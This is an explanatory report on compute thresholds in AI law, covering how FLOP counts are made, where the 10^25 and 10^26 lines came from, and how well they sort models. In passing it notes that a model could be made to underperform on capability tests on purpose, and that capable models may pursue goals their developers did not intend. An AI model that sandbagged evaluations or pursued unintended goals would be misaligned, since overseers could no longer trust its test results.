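# Simple numbers in AI policy: where they came from, how accurate they were, and whether they helped

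## What makes a number useful or misleading in policy

Arguments about how to govern artificial intelligence often depend on a single number. Lawmakers select AI models for special duties by the amount of computation used to train them. Export officials rate chips with a formula. Employment regulators compare hiring rates between groups under the four-fifths rule, which is older than modern AI. Advocates on every side quote probabilities of catastrophe, forecast dates and estimates of jobs lost. Many of these numbers stand in for something nobody can measure directly, such as danger or unfairness. The dispute over whether officials should govern by such numbers is much older than AI, and historians, economists and anthropologists had worked through much of it before any AI law existed.

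### Legal triggers and cited figures

A *legal trigger* is a number that lawmakers write into a rule so that duties begin once somebody reaches it. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and keep it secure, and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

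A *cited figure* is a number that officials or campaigners quote to argue for a decision, but that no rule depends on. If a senator quotes a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, the figure can affect the decision only by persuading people, because no duty depends on whether it is 10% or 9%.

A badly placed trigger burdens the wrong companies or misses companies it should cover, and people can often discover the mistake because the rule has a definite list of who must comply. A bad figure cited by an official may have no detectable effect, because the official might have made the same decision without it.

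### Proxies and their faults

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The standard example in AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the best first filter available, but calls it a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. Compute is only loosely related to capability, which is only loosely related to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that a compute figure should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

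*Legibility* is how easily outsiders can read, compare and check a number. Training compute is quite legible. Heim and Koessler calculate it for one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week to reach the European threshold. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check the total without learning the developer's secrets.

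*Accuracy* is how closely a number tracks the thing it stands for, and compute does worse on this. Heim and Koessler collect estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ greatly in capability.

A useful number is also *reliable*, meaning that two honest people who measure the same thing get the same result. In 2024 there was no standard method for counting training compute. The preamble to the EU Act adds together pretraining (the large first stage), the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, so one model can have two totals. They reply that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that such details hardly matter when the largest totals quadruple every year.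 That is a fair answer for a model far from the threshold, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is just below it, and it gets weaker as developers use more compute after pretraining.

*False precision* means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Suppose AI researchers in a survey guess the probability of catastrophe, with answers from under 1% to over 50%, and a press release gives the average as 14.4%. The average may be calculated correctly, but guesses that far apart don't justify the decimal. A round power of ten such as 10^25 mostly avoids this problem, because it doesn't look like the result of a careful risk calculation.

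### The case for simple numbers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, attributes officials' attachment to numbers to the pressures of administration, whereas the usual explanation is that they want some of the prestige of physics. Porter (1996) restates the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. A secure elite can ask the public to accept its judgment, but a weak or exposed profession has to rely on rules that strangers can follow. Porter therefore calls quantification "a technology of distance".

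Porter's best case is a legal trigger from 1936, when a flood control act required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one before Congress could authorize a project. Until then, the congressmen who oversaw the Corps had asked few hard questions, because they wanted dams and levees for their own districts. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competing with public dams and canals, sent people to the hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these fights, but afterwards the Corps found its discretion very hard to defend and had to spell out its methods. The ratio seems to have stopped few bad dams by itself, but it gave hostile outsiders something definite to attack, and checking by outsiders probably seldom achieves more than that.

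The same history shows what happens without reliability. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits was to decide which agency would build it. Each agency calculated the benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods came later, largely to prevent another such fight.

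A simple number can also bind people before a model exists. Developers can estimate training compute before they train a model, but testing for dangerous abilities requires a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares thresholds by when they can be determined, how measurable they are, and whether outsiders can verify them. It also gives a reason to limit the discretion of companies as well as officials. When New York let firms decide whether a rule covered them, the result was "widespread null compliance".

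Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros (2012) argued in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, that crude numbers can be easier to understand without being less accurate. They were discussing bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The international rules of 1988, known as Basel I, sorted assets into five risk weights, and a supervisor could work out the required ratio with pen and paper. Later versions let large banks estimate the weights with their own models. By 2012 a large bank needed several million calculations to work out its ratio. Credit models were typically fitted to 20 or 30 years of data and some market models to less than five, which was too little to justify the precision of the results.

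Haldane and Madouros tested whether the extra detail had helped. They compared two pre-crisis measures for about 100 banks with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. The risk-weighted capital ratio did not separate the banks that failed from those that survived. The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by assets without risk weights, did separate them, and was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed.

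Among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, the ranking reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure while the leverage ratio didn't. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complicated measures may work better where the risks are simpler, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because US banks already had to meet a minimum ratio and had responded by buying riskier assets. They also built a model of bank failure from five indicators. When they fitted it to only 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks worse than a constant did, because a complicated model fitted to few examples picks up noise. With 1,000 banks it beat the constant but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

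AI regulators have far fewer than 100 disasters to learn from, so the warning against elaborate formulas applies to them too, but that doesn't make any given simple number the right one. Haldane and Madouros could compare candidates against a record of failures, and no comparable record exists for dangerous AI models. They also say that simple rules "are not costless", because somebody with experience has to choose them. Many readers took the speech as a plea for less regulation. A month later, as Barbara Rehm reported in *U.K.'s Haldane*, Haldane explained that he was proposing simpler rules in exchange for structural reform of banking.

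### The case against

In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, calls the original a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, though some people cite it as if it were a theorem.

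Still, the pattern appears in many places. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests lose their value as indicators once scores become the goal of teaching. When English league tables counted pupils who reached grade C, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Wu's finding that under rules based on one metric, such as the reading from a crash-test dummy, firms without strong internal commitment to the wider aim mostly designed for the test. Goodhart points out that officials with a target want to announce success, so they may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

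How much less reliable a proxy becomes when people try to game it depends on why it tracked the thing it stands for. A school that drills pupils for an exam can raise their marks without teaching them much, but a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a less capable model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Heim and Koessler rely on this when they call compute hard to circumvent. They accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, but they count this as gradual progress, not evasion. That distinction describes motives accurately, but it matters less to a regulator with a fixed threshold, because a capable model falls below the threshold either way.

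In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott also complains that officials stop seeing whatever they don't count. His first example is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Foresters who answered to the treasury counted usable timber and little else, then replanted the woods in rows of a single species to suit the count. The first crop did well, but later ones sickened, partly because the new forests lacked the uncounted undergrowth, insects and fungi that had kept the soil healthy. The word *legibility* comes from this work. In an essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott contrasts the names that villagers give to people and places, which work for people who already know them, with the standardized names that guide an official "stranger".

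*The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies the point to military uses of AI. Defining the most advanced AI by FLOP and chips draws attention to what inspectors can examine at ports and in data centers, and away from who intends to use a system and how they fit it into their operations, which together determine whether it becomes a weapon. Uniform rules can also spread mistakes. When Parliament considered regulating their calculations in the nineteenth century, British actuaries warned that uniform state rules might produce "uniform errors", according to a passage of Porter's book quoted in *Book review: Trust in Numbers* (2024). Similarly, regulators who all copy one threshold will miss the same models.

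The economist Brad DeLong pointed out a weakness in Scott's argument in a reply, *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010). DeLong's example is Anoup, a tenant of the great landlord Flavius Apion in the sixth-century Roman empire. The emperor's officials could not see clearly into the countryside, but Apion's armed men could, so Anoup was hardly free. Likewise, the public does not gain freedom when officials cannot assess an AI model, because the developer still knows more about it than anyone else and decides what to do with it.

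### How a line sorts cases

Suppose that 100 AI models exist and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute line catches 20 models, 8 of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the line | 8 | 12 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Below the line | 2 (misses) | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The line misses 2 of the 10 dangerous models (20%) and wrongly flags 12 of the 90 harmless ones (about 13%). A model above the line has a 40% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.5% for a model below it, so the proxy is clearly informative. Yet the line classifies only 86 of the 100 models correctly, while treating every model as harmless would classify 90 correctly. Counting correct classifications is misleading here because it treats missing a dangerous model and flagging a harmless one as equally bad.

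Now move the line. The figures for the new positions are invented, but any imperfect proxy behaves in much this way.

| Position of the line | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 20 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Lower | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

If one miss does as much harm as *r* false alarms, the total harm, counted in false alarms, is 4*r* + 4 for the higher line, 2*r* + 12 for the original and 30 for the lower. The higher line is best if *r* is below 4, the original if *r* is between 4 and 9, and the lower if *r* is above 9.

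So the right place for a line depends on what happens to developers whose models cross it. If they only have to file a report, a false alarm does little harm, so *r* is large and a low line makes sense. If they are barred from releasing the model, each false alarm deprives the public of something useful, so the line should be higher. This is why Heim and Koessler want to use compute as an initial filter, followed by closer tests. Those tests can clear the 12 harmless models above the line, but they won't catch the 2 dangerous ones below it because nobody will test them.

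Goodhart's law can make the errors in the table worse even if the line doesn't move. If the developers of three dangerous models get them under the line without giving up any capability, 17 models remain above it, only 5 of them dangerous, and misses rise from 2 to 5. Officials might not notice, since they examine only the models above the line and have to guess at the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers keep the power to change the metric as well as the value. Changing the value mostly trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better metric.

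### Five questions about any number

1. Did the number cause the decision? A legal trigger causes duties by design, though somebody still chose where to put it. A cited figure may have changed votes, or it may have decorated a decision that officials had already made.
2. Did it sort cases correctly? For a trigger this means counting misses and false alarms, as far as anyone can. For a forecast or an estimate it means comparing the figure with what happened.
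3. Could outsiders check it? They need the method and the data, and they need to get the same answer when they repeat the calculation.
4. How did people change their behaviour? Companies may make their products safer, or they may redesign them to score well, and officials may start to protect the number.
5. What would officials have used instead? Any proxy looks poor beside perfect knowledge, which was never on offer. Porter's example is income tax, where every detailed rule breeds loopholes and every loophole breeds another rule. The alternatives are to trust citizens to pay a fair share, or to let experts tell each person what to pay. The experts might even do better than the rules, Porter allows, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

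## How training compute became a legal line

Since 2023, a US president, the European Union and three American states have used training compute to decide which AI developers owe special duties. Each set its main threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Officials have published little about why they chose those numbers. The consequences of crossing the threshold vary considerably from law to law.

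### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Once it has the correct token, working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only part of the network for each token, it counts only the parameters in use.

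Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one. European law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while under the state laws it isn't a frontier model.

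The other way is to count from the hardware, as in the earlier A100 example, but using the speed the chips actually achieved instead of their top speed. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) repeats two of the Commission's examples. One is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, as the formula predicts. The other used 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time and comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 490 trillion operations a second per chip, around half of an H100's top speed. The achieved speed is the uncertain part of this method, because somebody has to measure or estimate it. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research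 centre, recommends that developers report both counts, since a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

The formula, applied to Llama's main training run, leaves out any work Meta did on the model afterwards. Lawmakers have mostly wanted to include that work. California's current definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought this later work was too small to be worth counting. In 2025 Heim co-authored the Erben study, which proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters. One reason was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer used roughly 20% of its compute after pretraining.

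People also mistake the unit for a speed. FLOP in these laws is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has travelled. Fortune (2023), ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) and even *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a detailed comparison of the laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, all describe the thresholds as operations per second. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, also had rules for computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to reach a total of 10^26. A machine that did 10^26 operations every second would be a million times faster. So training compute is harder to understand for people who read about it in the news than for specialists who know the unit.

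### The argument for a compute line

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds comes down to five premises:

1. A model trained with more compute predicts text more accurately.
2. A model that predicts text more accurately can usually do more.
3. A model that can do more can cause more harm.
4. A developer can estimate training compute cheaply before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure.
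5. No rival measure tracks harm better while also being available that early.

They conclude that regulators should use training compute to choose which models to examine.

The link between compute and prediction has the best evidence. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws" to many training runs, and the error in a model's predictions falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. Abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, where performance stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, though people want the exact answer to a sum. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further.

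The step from ability to harm is the most debatable. Heim and Koessler give three reasons to expect more capable models to do more harm: people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes, the models may pursue goals their developers did not intend, and more people will rely on them, so their failures will affect more people. They concede that more capable models also make fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Harm also depends on things that a count of operations doesn't measure: who wants to cause it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with an attack.

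The argument is a chain, so the weaknesses of its three links compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8, which would be high in social science. If the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. That is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is a poor basis for deciding what a particular developer must do.

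The practical premise is stronger. Developers plan expensive training runs carefully, and Erben and colleagues think developers typically know a few weeks before pretraining begins that a model will cross the line. Cloud companies could confirm the figure, but Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act rules* (2023) reported that the EU leaves the count to the developers. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes regulators to demand data from cloud companies, and they doubt that comprehensive checking is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

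Training with more compute also costs more, so a line based on compute can spare universities and small firms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the costs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). An H100 chip at 40% efficiency does about 8 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second, so 10^26 operations take nearly 35 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added half as much again for bugs and failed runs, which gives $104 million for the American line of 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for the European line of 10^25. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed line gradually covers developers with smaller budgets.

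The claim that no other measure works better rests on a comparison with the alternatives. Estimating risk directly would be ideal, but there is little history to base an estimate on. Tests of a model's abilities are more closely related to risk than compute is, but they require a trained model, testers disagree about method, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. "Effective compute" adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, but there is no agreement on which measure of performance to adjust it by, and outsiders would need company secrets to calculate it. The number of users is easy to count only after a model is released.

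All this supports using compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler insist. They argue that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional the duties that depend on it should be. They accept compute as a trigger for reporting and testing, and for some precautions during the tests, provided that the developer can drop those precautions if the model proves harmless. They think most AI law shouldn't involve compute at all, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright as easily as a large one. They compare the filter to the EU's rules for online platforms, under which a service with at least 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it creates.

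In a 2024 paper quoted by ABC News, the computer scientist Sara Hooker sees "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. Their reply holds for a law that requires developers to report and run tests, but it would not hold for one that used compute alone to decide which safeguards are necessary.

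### Where the two numbers came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

The order gives no reason for either figure. Little is public about its drafting, and most of that comes from *Politico*, which reported that staff at RAND, a research institute, sent the White House "substantial" drafts and worked especially on the section containing the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a hostile letter to RAND in which Senator Ted Cruz cited both accounts. Neither account, as Cruz relays it,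 explains the choice of 10^26.

According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, so the order seems to have been aimed at the next generation. That explains why the line was above existing models, but 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 might have served as well. The biological line is harder to explain. Specialized biology models generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose ones, which is a reason for a lower number. But Heim and Koessler found so little research on scaling in biology that they were unsure whether a compute line made sense there.

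EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than six weeks after Biden signed the order. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the provisions on general-purpose models to the Commission and to proposals from the Spanish government, which then chaired the talks among member states. CSIS adds that the American threshold had become a benchmark for the negotiators. That may explain why the EU also based its threshold on the number of operations, but not why it set the threshold ten times lower.

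The closest thing to an official explanation came at a press briefing a few days after the deal. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* (2023) reports that, according to a Commission official, the aim was roughly to capture the frontier models of the day, and the scientific literature pointed to about that number. The Commission also maintained that lawmakers had not considered whether the line would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim, since there were very few other frontier models. Fortune cited experts who believed that only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. Two years later, even the Erben study, written for the Commission, said only that the number was "likely" meant to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

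The tenfold gap makes sense because the two thresholds had different aims. The Americans wanted to be notified of models beyond any that existed, while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on the best models already on the market. Critics disagreed about whether the European threshold would cover too little or too much. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high the day after the deal, because it caught only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models. Three months later, Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, since many could afford a $10 million training run. They could both be right, because Hacker was counting existing models and Clark was considering those about to be built.

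The Commission later set a second, lower threshold to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, a status that brings basic duties on documentation and copyright. The threshold was 10^22 in the draft guidelines and 10^23 in the final version of July 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Models built for narrow tasks can fall outside the category even if they exceed the threshold.

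### From the White House to the states

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) records that the bill came to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

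Wiener, unlike the White House, gave a reason in public. In a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, the senator defended 10^26 as "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that lacked the ability to cause critical harm. Wiener argued that the law could leave existing models alone because developers had already tested them for hazardous capabilities. This is a sensible argument for starting above the models of 2024, but it gets weaker once developers release models above the line. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three such models by May 2026.

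Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 10^26 threshold was not in force in any of these places for the rest of 2025.

The compute threshold came back in state laws. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by Wiener that again used 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. An early version had copied SB 1047's combination of compute and cost, but the final text followed SB 53. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts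 Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The White House never publicly justified the figure, and the order that introduced it is no longer in force, but three state laws now use it. Copying it makes practical sense because developers can do one count for all three states. But the repetition shouldn't count as evidence that danger begins near 10^26, because no state seems to have found that independently.

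Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws, and an order in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Other drafts of a federal law have circulated in 2026, and Anthropic's would set the threshold at 10^25, the same as the EU's. On compute alone, that would cover Llama 3.1 405B, which every state law leaves out.

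### What crossing the line does

| Law | Main line (FLOP) | Main consequences for a developer above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order (revoked) | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a cost condition | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor |
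| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 | Much the same as in California |
| SB 315, Illinois | 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |

(The three state laws now on the books reserve their fuller duties for large companies, which they identify by revenue.)

In Europe, crossing the line creates a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that the authorities treat the model as posing systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and can argue then that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Officials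 can therefore correct errors in either direction without changing the threshold.

The American states chose a more rigid rule, making 10^26 part of the definition of a frontier model. A developer can't exempt a model above the line by proving it harmless, and the definition excludes dangerous models below it. An early draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped the idea. This rigidity would be hard to defend if crossing the line brought severe restrictions. Since it mostly brings paperwork, the unfairness to the developer of a harmless model is small, though dangerous models below the line are still missed. John Bailey defends this lighter approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster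 than detailed rules can.

SB 1047 would have made more depend on the same number. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For this ban, compute was used only to select models, and the ban itself depended on an assessment of the risk. The shutdown requirement, however, would have applied before training began to any model that met the conditions on compute and cost, whatever later tests might find, so the number would have been more than a first filter.

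### Who may change the number

Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce replace the thresholds, after consulting other senior officials, and called for regular updates. SB 1047 would have given this task to a state agency from 2027 and kept the original figures in place until the agency acted.

SB 53 gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. The department has to consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. It must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour keeping some kind of compute line, since few other measures would meet them.

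The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

Neither reason settles whether the threshold should go up or down. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a regulator who wanted the threshold to keep representing the same level of ability would have to cut it from 10^25 operations to about 6 × 10^23 within three years. But this would cover a great many small developers, which is an argument for raising the threshold instead. Cheaper hardware also lets more developers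 cross the threshold, although it doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters of the Act misunderstood this.

The right threshold depends on whether it is meant to mark a fixed level of ability or the current frontier. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests the frontier, and the frontier has been moving up. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 national governments in the EU had joined the experts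 in asking for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, and enforcement was due to begin in August.

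## Whether the compute line picks out the right models

Nobody has a list of dangerous AI models, so nobody can count how many a real compute threshold misses or how many safe models it flags. Researchers can still count the models above a threshold and check whether the most capable ones are among them. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP has done better than forecasters expected on the count, since few models seem to have crossed it. But it has done badly at catching the most capable models, because some of those from 2026 used less compute.

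### Counting the models above the line

Epoch AI has published a list of models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The list runs to about the middle of 2025 and contains 33 models. Epoch AI thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule them out.

Few developers publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates. If a developer has disclosed a model's parameters and training tokens, or its chips and training time, Epoch AI uses the standard counting methods. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. Its researchers use models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then use those curves to estimate the other model's compute from its scores. When they tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model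 Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European line, but they estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores, which is above it. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 entries high-precision and calls ten speculative.

Estimates of training compute made from benchmark scores can't be used to test whether compute tracks ability, because they are based on the assumption that it does. They also tend to be too high for developers with unusually efficient methods.

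The list looks odd as a selection of dangerous models. It includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI also searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none, yet *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, includes biological attacks among the dangers regulators have in mind when they use these thresholds. Old models also stay on the list. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, will remain above the European line however far it falls behind the frontier.

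Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will cross the American line. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from how much the developer spends on chips, how much computation a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that the year's other models are spread out below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Drawing the expected number of models from that distribution gives a count above any line. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of new models grows by 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction, and in the aggressive one, someone has a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

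| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The median projection was about ten such models by 2026. But CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates, counted only three by May 2026, so even the conservative scenario now looks high.

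Developers may have trained fewer huge models than the trend implied, or published too little for outsiders to recognize the ones they did train, or both. The projection covers only notable models that the public knows about. It also counts a base model and everything built on it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together add one to the total.

The European line of 10^25 FLOP will cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast, projects between 103 and 306 above it by the end of 2028.

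The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* objects that lawmakers wanted to cover a handful of systems and will end up covering a couple of hundred. This is a fairly mild problem for the American state laws, because a developer that has already written a safety framework for one model has much less to do for its fifth. It is worse in Europe, where developers have to test each model above the line, and worst for the regulators, who have to read the results. Erben and colleagues had the regulators' workload in mind when they suggested a line that would leave the Commission with only 10 to 20 models.

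### How capable models stay below the line

The links from compute to prediction and from prediction to ability hold up well when developers keep their methods the same. But a law has to compare models that different companies made in different years with different methods.

Better algorithms are the simplest reason the comparison fails. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to tokens, so the same reduction in tokens would cut a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP to less than 10^25.

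Distillation can also produce a capable model that falls below the compute line. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a model above the line. The Center for Data Innovation notes that legislators removed that clause in March 2026, when they amended the law to bring it into line with California's. The change reopened a gap that the original drafters had closed.

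Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 10^16, and if it makes 100 such attempts and keeps the best, the total reaches 10^18. The model's training compute and legal status are the same in every case. At the chip speed and price that Clark assumed, 10^18 operations take one H100 about 20 minutes and cost roughly 70 cents. Chips usually run less efficiently when answering than when training, but even ten times that price would not deter somebody planning an attack.

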